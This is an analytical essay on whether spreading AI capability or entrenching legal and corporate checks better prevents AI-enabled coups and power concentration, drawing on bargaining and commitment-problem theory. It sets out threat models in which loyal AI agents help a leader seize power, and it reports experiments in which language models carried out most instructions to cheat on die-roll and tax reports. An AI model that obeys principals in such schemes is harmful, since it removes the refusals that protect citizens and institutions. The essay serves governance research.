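# Spreading AI capability widely versus binding its holders in advance

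## The problem and the two strategies

Even if engineers learned to make AI systems that reliably carry out orders, there would still be a risk that whoever gives the orders could use them to seize a country with hardly any human help. There are two broad ways to prevent this. One is to spread AI capability so widely that nobody gets far enough ahead to overpower the rest. The other is to assume that someone will lead, and try to bind that leader in advance with laws, charters and contracts that are hard to undo.

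### Why obedience is a problem

An AI system's principal is the person or body whose orders it carries out. Human subordinates also have principals, in a sense, but they can refuse orders. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out in its document on how Claude should behave that people who grab power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply, and that the attempt fails when enough of them refuse. Any large undertaking depends on cooperation in the same way. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, and somebody has to convince all those people that the work is at least acceptable.

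This was tested in South Korea on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament with orders to break down the door and pull the members out. Police blocked the entrances, and some members climbed the fence. Parliament still passed a resolution against the decree, and martial law ended six hours after it began. The Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office. In its ruling, published in English as The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, the judges attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. Won (2025), in *Testing Democratic Resilience*, notes that parliament passed a similar resolution in 1952, but the president ignored it. In her account, citizens, soldiers, police and officials responded differently in 2024.

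Carrying out orders slowly can also be prudent. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to nine to eighteen years in prison for their roles in martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that can do computer-based tasks as competently as a human expert. A shorter essay, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), calls agents "AI henchmen" if they have learned loyalty to their principal but no independent duty to the law. A court cannot meaningfully punish such agents, so the prospect of punishment would not deter them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's examples range from a special-forces unit that kills a president's rival on command to a tax office that picks political opponents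 for audit and leaves no trace of having decided to.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that AI agents were more compliant than human agents, at least for petty dishonesty. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls on their behalf, with a payoff that rose from one cent for a reported one to six cents for a reported six. A second experiment used tax declarations. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40% of the instructions that called for outright cheating, although the experimenters paid them to comply. Four language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task.

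Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and the stakes were a few cents, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a current model would do for a general attempting a coup. The finding on safeguards may stay relevant longer. In the die-roll task, three of the four models still mostly complied after a general reminder about fairness. An explicit prohibition, which the experimenters added to the end of the principal's own message, worked best. That remedy requires someone other than the principal to control what the model reads, and a chief executive or head of state who controls the whole system can leave the prohibition out.

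Developers can train models to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs have required, and to refuse even when the request comes from Anthropic. But models may not refuse when it matters most. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes a plausible failure in which an army hurriedly buys robots during a crisis. The robots have been trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict. Citizens could also lose their power to refuse. If AI agents enforce the law perfectly, civil disobedience stops working, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that such enforcement would also give unprecedented legal power to the companies or governments that direct the agents.

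### Gaps, leads and exclusive access

Staff can check a would-be ruler by disobeying. Rival parties, other ministries, competing companies and foreign states can also resist from outside, as long as their means are roughly comparable to the ruler's. AI could weaken both checks.

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the best AI available to one actor and the best available to others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses game theory to model two competing states and represents this gap as Δ, the frontrunner's advantage over the laggard. If both states play the same strategy, a larger Δ makes the frontrunner more likely to win.

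A lag is the time a follower needs to reach a level the leader has already reached, while a gap is how far ahead the leader is at a given moment. The size of the gap depends on both the lag and the speed of progress. If capability on some measure doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months leaves the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With a doubling time of six months, a follower who is six months behind has half of what the leader has. If AI systems took over AI research and the doubling time fell to one month, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same lag would leave the follower with one sixty-fourth. This is why Forethought is concerned about delays of only months, which already separate a company's first internal use of a model from its public release.

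A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all opposition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2014 with an AI system as the holder, but writers on governance now apply it to the people or states that control such a system. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, place it at the centre of what they call the dominance doctrine. Adherents of this doctrine expect the first actor whose AI can improve AI to pull further ahead with each round of improvement, then use its lead to build weapons and cyber tools that easily neutralise every opponent. Adherents of the rival replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without ever producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others.

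Nobody has settled that dispute. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that the holder be able to sustain its position indefinitely, and cautions that such an advantage may not be possible at all. But seizing one country takes a much smaller advantage than overpowering the world. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

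For that, a small group would need exclusive access, meaning that only one person or small group can use a powerful capability. Forethought expects this to happen partly because the number of developers will shrink, as rising training costs force some to drop out or a government merges the remaining projects in the name of security. A project that automates its own research may also leave the others behind, and can then protect its lead by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

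Access may narrow inside the leading project at the same time. Companies will probably keep their models' most dangerous skills, such as hacking and weapons design, away from the public and many of their own employees. This is a sensible precaution against terrorists, but it also helps to concentrate access. A chief executive can still demand an unrestricted and unmonitored version, and a head of state can do the same by citing national security. Many researchers currently need the strongest models to do their jobs, but once AI does the research, that need disappears and access narrows to the people at the top.

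A group with such access could develop weapons without employing anyone who might blow the whistle, or break into autonomous systems that the army already uses. It could also get superhuman advice on elections, propaganda and the weak points of the constitution. Forethought argues that a takeover would still be hard if everyone had the same tools, because different actors could keep one another in check. Such concentration of access is also far from certain. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that runaway AI improvement may never start, or may stall and let other developers catch up, and that commercial competition may keep strong models spread among many groups.

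### Spreading capability and binding its holders

Diffusion is the spread of AI capability to more actors, by release, sale, sharing, copying or independent development. As a strategy it aims at a multipolar world, one in which several actors hold comparable AI capability. It takes several forms, and they differ a good deal in what the recipients get and whether anyone can take it back:

- Developers can publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once copies are in circulation, the publisher cannot recall them.
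- Rival developers can each build models near the frontier. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, lets followers catch up cheaply.
- A developer can sell broad access to a closed model, one that outsiders can use only through its developer's own service. Customers get the use of the model and no hold over it. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) treats frontier AI as a chokepoint of the kind that financial messaging networks became: a state that controls the products and the cloud services behind them can cut others off, or watch what they do.
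- A developer can share a capability with named institutions, such as auditors, legislatures and oversight bodies, and withhold it from everyone else.
- Several countries can develop frontier AI, so that no single government can close or commandeer every project.

Entrenchment means making a rule deliberately hard to repeal or ignore before the actor it binds becomes powerful. The classic case is a constitutional rule, such as the Korean parliament's right to demand an end to martial law. Statutes can serve a similar purpose. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that the US Congress fund government AI agents only on condition that the agents follow the law. States can also bind each other through treaties. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the counterintuitive proposal that each country insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of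 their military systems.

Companies can also bind themselves, through a charter that gives a body other than management a veto, or through contracts that limit what a government may do with the models it buys. Forethought observes that laws are hard to pass and hard to remove, while internal company policies are easy to adopt and easy to remove.

Rules trained into models differ from the other constraints because a model may refuse its maker today, but the maker can train a different model tomorrow. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says it is obviously too early for Anthropic to make the constitution difficult to amend. He is probably right, since the text will need many corrections, but that means its rules are not yet entrenched.

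The strategies can overlap. A statute that obliges a developer to give the legislature access to its best model entrenches a piece of diffusion.

### Three things called concentration

Arguments about whether AI is "concentrated" often go wrong because the word covers three separate questions. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, an essay responding to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, separates who develops the models from who runs them as a service and who directs what they do.

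Suppose two companies develop every frontier model and run them all in their own data centres, while a billion customers rent the models and set them whatever tasks they like. Development and operation are then highly concentrated, but the power to direct the models is widely spread. Observers could reasonably call this industry a duopoly or call it democratic.

A critic of the essay replied that the three form a dependency chain, since whoever develops or hosts the models can cut everyone else off at the critical moment. The essay's defence is an analogy with Amazon's rented servers. Amazon could in principle take the servers back for its own use, but it relies on its customers' payments, and law and contract can protect a customer's control much as they protect a bank account. That seems a fair description of the present, but it depends on the host needing its customers. A company needs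 them less if its AI workforce can earn more, or do more, under the company's own direction.

The distinction matters because each form of diffusion spreads something different. Broad paid access lets more people direct a model but changes nothing else about who controls it. Open weights let many people run a model that only one company was able to develop. Rival developers spread development, but if three rival companies each gave their chief executive sole use of their best model, three people would have exclusive access to near-frontier models.

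### A developer six months ahead

Suppose that in January a company finishes a model that does AI research better than its own staff, and that every other developer will need until July to match it. Only the company's chief executive and a dozen colleagues have access to the unreleased model.

A government that had bet on diffusion would have spent the preceding years trying to prevent such a gap. It would have made sure that several developers had the chips and staff to compete, encouraged open-weight releases, welcomed frontier projects in allied countries, and arranged for auditors and legislators to use any new model as soon as the executives could. When January comes, it relies on those other actors to have AI good enough to detect and counter what the leader is doing, and to be willing to use it. Some of the usual ways of catching up don't help at this point, because other developers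 can't distil a model without seeing its outputs, and last year's open-weight models lack the new model's abilities.

A government that had chosen entrenchment would have allowed the lead and prepared for it. A statute would require the company to report the model, and the company's charter would require more than one signature for any large use of it. The developers would have trained the model to refuse to help anyone seize power, including its owners. For enforcement to work, someone outside the company must learn of a breach, and a court or regulator with weaker AI must enforce its decision against a company with stronger AI. The trained refusals last only if the people who hold the weights don't undo them.

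Under either strategy, the danger may continue after a company loses its lead. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the rivals of a company named Apex AI begin their own rapid improvement within months of Apex. Apex has meanwhile used its early lead to secure three of the nine seats on the council that directs all American AI development, and it supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. It keeps this position for years.

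The main risk of spreading capability is proliferation, in which dangerous capability reaches actors who may use it for mass harm. How serious this is depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers more than defenders. The main risk of relying on entrenchment is that the checks fail once someone powerful has a reason to break them.

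## Theory: whether rivals restrain power better than rules

Checks on a future leader are easiest to adopt while nobody is strong enough to break them. But an actor who is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's bargain, because everyone can see that the actor will gain by breaking it later. Political scientists and economists call this a commitment problem, and it arises even when nobody is malicious or misinformed. They developed the theory mainly to explain wars and the spread of voting rights.

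### Why a rising power cannot bind itself

War is destructive, so two states that know each other's strength should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why they sometimes fail to agree on one. In one of his models, a rising state and a declining state divide something valuable, such as disputed territory, again and again. In each period the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The rising state's chance of winning a war will jump in the second period and then stay at the higher level. The argument goes like this:

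1. From the second period on, the rising state will demand as much as its new strength allows, leaving its opponent just enough to make war not worthwhile.
2. The declining state foresees this in the first period, while it is still relatively strong.
3. The rising state would like to buy peace, but it can only hand over what is in dispute now. It can't hand over the later periods, because nobody will be able to stop it from changing its mind.
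4. If the coming loss of power is large compared with the cost of a war, one period of generous terms doesn't make up for it, and the declining state attacks at once.

Both sides understand each other's motives perfectly. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not an invasion. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. Its leaders might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans once Russia was stronger, but nobody could have enforced such a promise, so it was not worth proposing. Fearon doesn't think this logic caused the First World War by itself, but it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

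Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several kinds of conflict that Fearon had treated separately share one mechanism, in which bargaining breaks down because power shifts too far between one round and the next. Let Δ be the coming rise in one side's chance of winning, and *d* the share of the disputed goods that fighting would destroy. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side prefers to fight when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the disputed goods, the declining side prefers to fight when its rival's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points.

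A gradual shift in power is less likely to lead to war. Powell discusses a related model by Fearon in which territory is a source of military strength, so each concession leads to further demands. If small concessions change the odds of winning a war only slightly, the two states never fight, but the weaker one keeps giving up territory.

The problem also occurs inside countries. In Powell's example, one Congress can't bind the next. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used the problem to explain why ruling elites gave ordinary people the vote. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) set out a simplified version of their model when it awarded them and Simon Johnson that year's economics prize. In this version, an elite first decides whether to extend the vote. The masses then decide whether to revolt, and everyone chooses where to invest. Finally, whoever holds power sets taxes. An elite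 that promised low taxes would therefore break its promise once the investments were in place. The masses expect this, so they keep their assets in an informal sector, where they earn less but can hide part of their income.

Some invented numbers make the result easier to see. Suppose each person can earn 10 in the formal economy. Under elite rule, ordinary people earn 6 in the informal sector and lose half of it, so they keep 3. A revolution always succeeds but destroys part of the economy:

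- If it would destroy 40%, everyone would end up with 6. The masses would revolt, so the elite does better to extend the vote and keep its own 10.
- If it would destroy 80%, everyone would end up with 2. The masses put up with elite rule, and the elite goes on taking their money.

In this model, the elite shares power only because nobody believes its promises. If the two sides could sign an enforceable contract, the elite would offer better terms and never extend the vote. Extending the vote is more credible than a promise because it changes who makes later decisions.

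Acemoglu and Robinson also distinguish legal power, which comes from rules about who decides, from actual power, which comes from wealth, weapons and the ability to organise. Transferring legal power alone may not be enough, because in their 2001 model the elite can retake control of a new democracy through a coup.

### A leader who expects to need nobody

The company in the earlier example finishes a powerful AI model in January and expects a six-month lead. The best time to bargain with it is the previous autumn, when it still needs chips, electricity, staff and permits, and a government could still halt the project. Its chief executive then has a strong incentive to promise that auditors will see the model and that no single person will control it, and may mean it. But the promises cover what happens after January. If by March the company's AI can replace its staff, earn its money and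 outmanoeuvre its regulator, the people who accepted the promises will have little power to enforce them.

A head of state who expects to command a loyal automated army is in a similar position. In the Academy's model, such an army makes revolution more destructive for the people attempting it. That is the change from 40% to 80% in the example above, and it leaves the elite with no reason to concede anything.

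Foreign governments may anticipate this too. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states approaching superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant. That inference needs an extra step, because the standard account doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem, as Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace*. An attack on a data centre might delay a project by a year and leave the attacker facing the same problem again, with a rival that is now hostile.

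The theory relies on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that people break promises whenever they benefit from it. Some executives and officials would keep their word, although others can't reliably tell which ones, and a successor may be different. The second is that there will be a large, fast shift in power. If AI progress never gives anyone a decisive advantage, a developer that breaks its promises will still have to face angry customers, courts and governments, as companies do now.

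### Rules as a way to coordinate

Presidents who command large armies regularly leave office after losing elections, although nobody stronger forces them to go. The commitment problem, taken literally, seems to imply that they would stay.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, explains restraint on rulers as the result of coordination among citizens. A ruler can't survive if everyone withdraws support at once, but can get away with mistreating one group while sharing the proceeds with another. Resistance is dangerous, so each group will resist only if it expects the others to join in. A constitution helps by publicly setting limits in advance. People who disagree about almost everything else can then recognise the same act as a violation and expect one another to respond, which makes it in officials' own interest to stay within the limits.

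Legal scholars have extended this account. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, also put coordination at the centre of legal order. Daryl Levinson, in *Parchment and Politics* (2011), asks why powerful people obey constitutions. His answer is partly coordination and partly that people build organisations and careers around existing institutions, so replacing them becomes difficult even for those who would have designed them differently.

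The Academy gives similar reasons why democracy persists. Once people can vote, they form parties and trade unions, which would lose what they have built if democracy fell. The masses also gain better control over the military. The Academy adds that all 27 countries that one dataset classified as democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020. Comparing only two dates misses collapses in between, such as Germany's in 1933, which weakens this evidence.

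South Korea's response to martial law in 2024 fits the coordination account well, because parliament's vote to lift martial law gave soldiers, police and citizens the same public reason to stop cooperating. But if a ruler had an automated army and economy, citizens could coordinate perfectly and still have nothing to withhold that the ruler needed.

Supporters can matter as much as citizens in restraining a leader. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, considers a leader who must recruit followers by promising to reward them after victory. The followers worry that the leader will break the promise after winning. The leader can recruit more of them by accepting a court of supporters that could bring the leader down, so even an autocrat may want some constitutional limits. A leader who can rely on AI agents trained to obey doesn't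 have to promise them rewards, and so loses this reason to accept a court.

Coordination still works among actors who have comparable AI. Three companies and two governments with similar models could agree on what counts as a violation and act together against whoever commits one. Each could still withhold something or fight back. So a rule can survive after the leader stops depending on ordinary people, if rivals can enforce it.

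Rivals also need the rule, because without it the leader could buy off one company with a share of the proceeds, just as Weingast's ruler buys off one group of citizens, or each company could wait for another to take the risk. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances among people, states, businesses and AI systems, but acknowledges that these mechanisms assume there is already a governance structure that can distribute power. A constitution can preserve a spread of power and make it more effective, but it's much less clear that a constitution can restore one that has disappeared.

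### Safeguards that are costly to remove

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but it still expects safeguards to reduce the risk substantially.

Some safeguards require another party's consent to remove. A government can't by itself rewrite the terms of service under which it buys AI. If it tried to abolish transparency requirements, other powerful actors might resist because they would lose information they rely on. Forethought also recommends making security measures cheap and convenient, so that a chief executive will find it harder to claim that the measures slow down important work.

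A supplier's terms restrain a government only while the government needs that supplier. They do nothing once the government has an equally good model of its own, or when the supplier's own chief executive is seizing power. The convenience argument has a similar limit, because leaders need an excuse for removing a safeguard only if they have to persuade colleagues, and they no longer have to once they have replaced those colleagues with AI.

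Technical measures can last a bit longer. Forethought suggests recording a digital fingerprint of a model right after training and storing it in several safe places, so that others can later check whether anyone has tampered with the model. The leader can't erase copies of the fingerprint that others hold. But a fingerprint only reveals tampering. Someone else still has to be able to respond, and the leader has to keep allowing the checks.

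Forethought's second reason is that many power grabs are opportunistic. Someone who would never set out to build a private army might still misuse one that already existed. Rules that keep anyone from drifting into sole control could therefore prevent most attempts, even if a determined person could get around them. This seems to be the strongest of the replies, because it relies on stopping the opportunity from arising, not on defeating a leader who already has a decisive advantage. For instance, if a company always needs approval from several people to run a model without its safeguards, its chief executive may never be in a position where taking over is easy. The reply is weakest against someone who has wanted power from the start and is willing to spend years removing obstacles.

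The third reason is uncertainty about who will lead. As long as several companies and governments might come out ahead, each has an interest in rules that would protect it if another did. Forethought hopes that a broad consensus formed now would let powerful actors keep one another in check later. Uncertainty is a good reason to sign such rules early, but it gives little reason to expect the winner to keep them, because the January company no longer needs protection from its rivals once it knows it is ahead.

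The rules can still be useful if they start building up other organizations before the leader is known. A regulator that has spent three years hiring experts, or a second developer that has received chips under the agreement, will still exist after the leader loses interest in the agreement.

### Rivals have commitment problems too

Equal rivals don't necessarily restrain each other. Fearon compares two armed states to gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have an open gunfight. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't restrain them in the usual way, because the victim of a successful shot can't retaliate.

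Powell's version specifies when this temptation rules out any stable agreement. Suppose again that fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and that both sides are patient. No agreement will hold if attacking first, rather than waiting to be attacked, raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Two equally strong rivals exceed that threshold if each would win 65% of the time by attacking first and 35% of the time by waiting.

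If AI makes a surprise cyberattack very effective, a small capability gap might not produce peace. A third rival could help, since an attacker would have to worry about the rival it didn't hit. Fearon himself doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every possible agreement, and he notes that leaders did not reason that way even in July 1914. He thinks they more likely leave less room for agreement, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

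Maintaining a balance of power also costs money. Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Companies and governments that must keep paying for frontier AI to avoid falling behind could likewise decide that trying to eliminate a rival would cost less than continuing to compete.

### Buterin's case for diffusion

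Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues for the diffusion strategy in his essay *Balance of power* (December 2025). He worries about large companies as well as large governments. His argument starts from returns to scale, where an actor with twice the resources of a competitor can often make more than twice the progress. If nothing counteracts this, the gap between them widens every year.

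Buterin says two things historically counteracted it. Large organisations were hard to manage, and their knowledge leaked out as employees changed jobs, competitors took products apart, and poorer countries learned from richer ones through trade. He thinks both forces have weakened. Automation reduces the number of people an organisation has to coordinate. Companies can also now sell products that customers can use but can't inspect, modify or control, so although ideas may spread faster over the internet, control doesn't spread with them. Someone who bought a machine a century ago could open it up and copy the parts, whereas a customer of a closed AI model sees only its answers.

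His remedy is for governments to require more diffusion. He points to several existing policies as precedents:

- The European Union requires common technical standards, such as the USB-C charging port, which make it harder for a company to lock customers into its own products.
- China has made foreign companies share technology as a condition of doing business there.
- American efforts to ban non-compete agreements let employees take their know-how to a rival.

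He also suggests a tax that would be higher for more proprietary products and fall to zero for companies that share their technology openly. He favours "adversarial interoperability", or building products that work with a dominant company's service without asking its permission. Alongside these measures, he supports defensive technology, which would make a world with many capable actors safer.

A common charging port would do little about a six-month lead in frontier AI. Staff mobility would do much more, because researchers know which experiments failed and why, and they can take that knowledge to a competitor. But this works only while people do the research. If AI systems take it over, most of the know-how will stay on the company's computers, out of departing employees' reach. The tax would make secrecy more expensive, though probably not expensive enough to deter a company that expects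 to overpower everyone else.

### How quickly followers must catch up

Whether diffusion can keep a gap small depends on how fast the leader is pulling away. A simple model, constructed here for illustration and not taken from Buterin, shows the relationship. Suppose the leader's capability grows at a rate *g*₁ per year. The follower's grows at *g*₂ through its own work, and the follower also closes a share *c* of the remaining gap each year by learning from the leader. Let *R* be the leader's capability divided by the follower's. Its growth rate is

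*g*₁ − *g*₂ − *c*(*R* − 1).

As the leader gets further ahead, the follower has more to copy relative to its own size. Eventually the copying cancels out the leader's faster growth, and the ratio settles at

*R* = 1 + (*g*₁ − *g*₂)/*c*.

| Share of the gap closed each year | Leader grows 2 points faster | Leader grows 20 points faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 11 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 3 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 2 |

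If capability diffuses slowly, at 2% a year, a leader with a small growth advantage ends up with twice the follower's capability, and a leader with a large advantage ends up with eleven times as much. Diffusion would have to be ten times as fast to reduce the larger lead to double.

The ratio gets there slowly. If the two start level and diffusion is 2%, ten years of a 2-point advantage bring the ratio to only about 1.2, and ten years of a 20-point advantage bring it to about 5. A policy that looks successful in its first few years may therefore still lead to a very unequal result.

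The model is less reassuring if a lead itself speeds up growth, as Buterin's returns to scale imply and as AI that does AI research might cause. Suppose the leader's growth advantage is *a* when the two are level and rises by *b* for each unit of *R* above 1. The ratio then settles at 1 + *a*/(*c* − *b*), but only if *c* is larger than *b*. With *a* = 2 points and *c* = 2%, the stable ratio is 2 without this feedback, 3 if *b* is 1 point, and 5 if *b* is 1.5 points. If *b* is 2 points or more, there is no stable ratio and the gap keeps growing.

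The numbers are invented, and capability isn't a single, easily measured quantity. The model also doesn't establish what ratio would be dangerous, since a leader with twice the capability might be unable to overpower anyone in one field but able to do so easily in another. The model does show why diffusion could work for years and then suddenly stop working if AI research becomes automated and *b* rises past *c*.

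### Sharing that a leader cannot take back

The leader partly controls *c*, even though it appears fixed in the formula. A company can stop publishing its research, withdraw its best model from sale and keep the next one for internal use. It has the strongest reason to do this when its lead is becoming valuable. A law that requires sharing would forbid this, but mandatory diffusion has its own commitment problem because, like any rule, the law works only if the leader is willing to obey it or somebody can enforce it.

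Fearon's analysis suggests that if a rising state can reliably transfer sources of its new strength to others, it may want to do so, because a rival that expects to remain strong has less reason to attack now. This is how he interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains.

The transfer has to be hard to reverse, as with open weights or chips already in a rival's own data centres. Neither paid access to a closed model nor a promise to share next year's model qualifies.

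The recipients also need time to build on what they receive, and old model weights lose value as newer models improve, so a one-off transfer protects less when progress is fast. Chips, expertise and the ability to train new models stay useful longer, but rivals need them before one developer pulls ahead. In Fearon's model, the rising state gives up some of its strength only because its opponent can still attack. A developer likewise has a reason to accept strong rivals while a government can still shut it down, but may have no such reason a few months later if the government has lost that power.

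## Theory: what spreading capability costs

Spreading capability makes misuse more likely, and developers who race each other have less time to make their systems safe. A policy can make one of these problems worse without affecting the other, because misuse depends mostly on how many people can use a capability, while racing depends on how many developers are competing to build the next one.

### Misuse when many people hold the means

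Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey, partly because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery were enough to make one. Physicists there could not have kept the secret for long, governments could not have confiscated all the glass, and the threat of punishment would not have stopped everyone.

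Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nobody can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

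The argument relies heavily on the variety of motives. A few people would cause mass destruction out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual". The more people can use a weapon, the likelier it is that one of them belongs to this group, and elementary probability shows how quickly the risk grows. If each of *N* holders has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

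1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* at 0.1%, ten holders give a risk of about 1% a year, a hundred give 9.5% and a thousand give 63%.

The formula treats all holders as equally dangerous. An auditing body that vets its staff is presumably safer than an anonymous stranger with a downloaded model, so the argument counts against some forms of diffusion much more than others. A second and third frontier developer add only two holders, while open weights add everyone with the hardware and skill to use them.

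The formula also assumes that the holders' risks are independent. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the weapon doesn't work for anyone, and that if it does work, each holder's annual chance of causing a catastrophe is 0.2%. The average is still 0.1%, but a thousand holders now give a risk of 43%, because adding holders makes no difference if the weapon doesn't work. Finally, the formula leaves out defence. If police, air filters or software patches stop 99 of every 100 attempts, a thousand holders are about as dangerous as ten with no defence.

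Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how destructive a new technology would be. The same should apply to halving the number of holders, but it matters much more whether ten institutions or ten million people have access.

For biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that customers don't own the machines. A closed AI model works in much the same way. To guard against dangers more generally, states would need enough surveillance to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. He describes a world in which everybody wears a camera and microphone monitored by AI, and calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Whoever ran such a system would have extraordinary power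 over everyone else. If a dangerous capability spreads too far, frightened people may accept the concentration of power that spreading it was meant to avoid.

The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage with guns, germs or hacking, though many people in technology warn of such a trend. He also worries about basing policy on very unlikely extremes. The lack of a trend is weak evidence about new technology, since a black ball would have no precedent, but it is a good reason not to treat *p* as if anyone had measured it.

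### How attack and defence change with scale

Spreading capability gives better tools to defenders as well as attackers. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that this balance can shift even when both sides increase their efforts in equal proportion.

One of their models concerns unknown flaws in software. An attacker can exploit a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it too. Let there be *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. If each side's discoveries are random, the attacker can expect to end up with this many usable flaws:

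*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has only 9 again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but eventually the defender finds nearly all of them and leaves the attacker few to exploit.

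Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can concentrate its forces on the gaps in a thinly spread army, but a large enough army can hold the whole line. The Allied landing in Normandy in 1944 succeeded partly because German forces had to cover many plausible landing sites. With far more troops on both sides, the Germans could have comfortably defended every site.

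Where software now stands on this curve depends partly on the model's assumptions. The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. It also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, although similar AI tools may lead both to the same ones, which would help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-run effect of automated flaw discovery ambiguous, but they expect it to favour defence decisively if defenders can ever find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

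In the model, a flaw also becomes harmless once the defender finds it. In practice, somebody must write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine. The delay is even longer in biology, because someone must make and distribute a vaccine before a population can use it. Good results for defenders in software would therefore be weak evidence that defenders would do well against pathogens.

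*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) is more optimistic about technology in general. Part of its evidence is a long-run graph of deaths in conflict, which has no apparent trend. Cullen O'Keefe replies in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. That seems right, since death rates also depend on how often people choose to fight. For example, cities are hard to defend against nuclear weapons, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945.

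### Building the defences first

Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) accepts that diffusion is dangerous where attack is easy, and proposes to make defence easier. The name stands for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people and preferring those that work without a powerful central authority. His examples include air filtering, testing wastewater for new diseases, and vaccines that ordinary medical facilities could make from published instructions. In terms of the misuse formula, he wants to lower the chance that any one attempt succeeds, so that *N* can safely be large.

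Buterin thinks the defensive and democratic aims depend on each other, because liberal and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. Where attack is easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or someone offers to protect them and then stays in charge permanently. He also thinks central authorities can be the source of danger, and points to government-funded research that made viruses more dangerous and may have caused the Covid pandemic.

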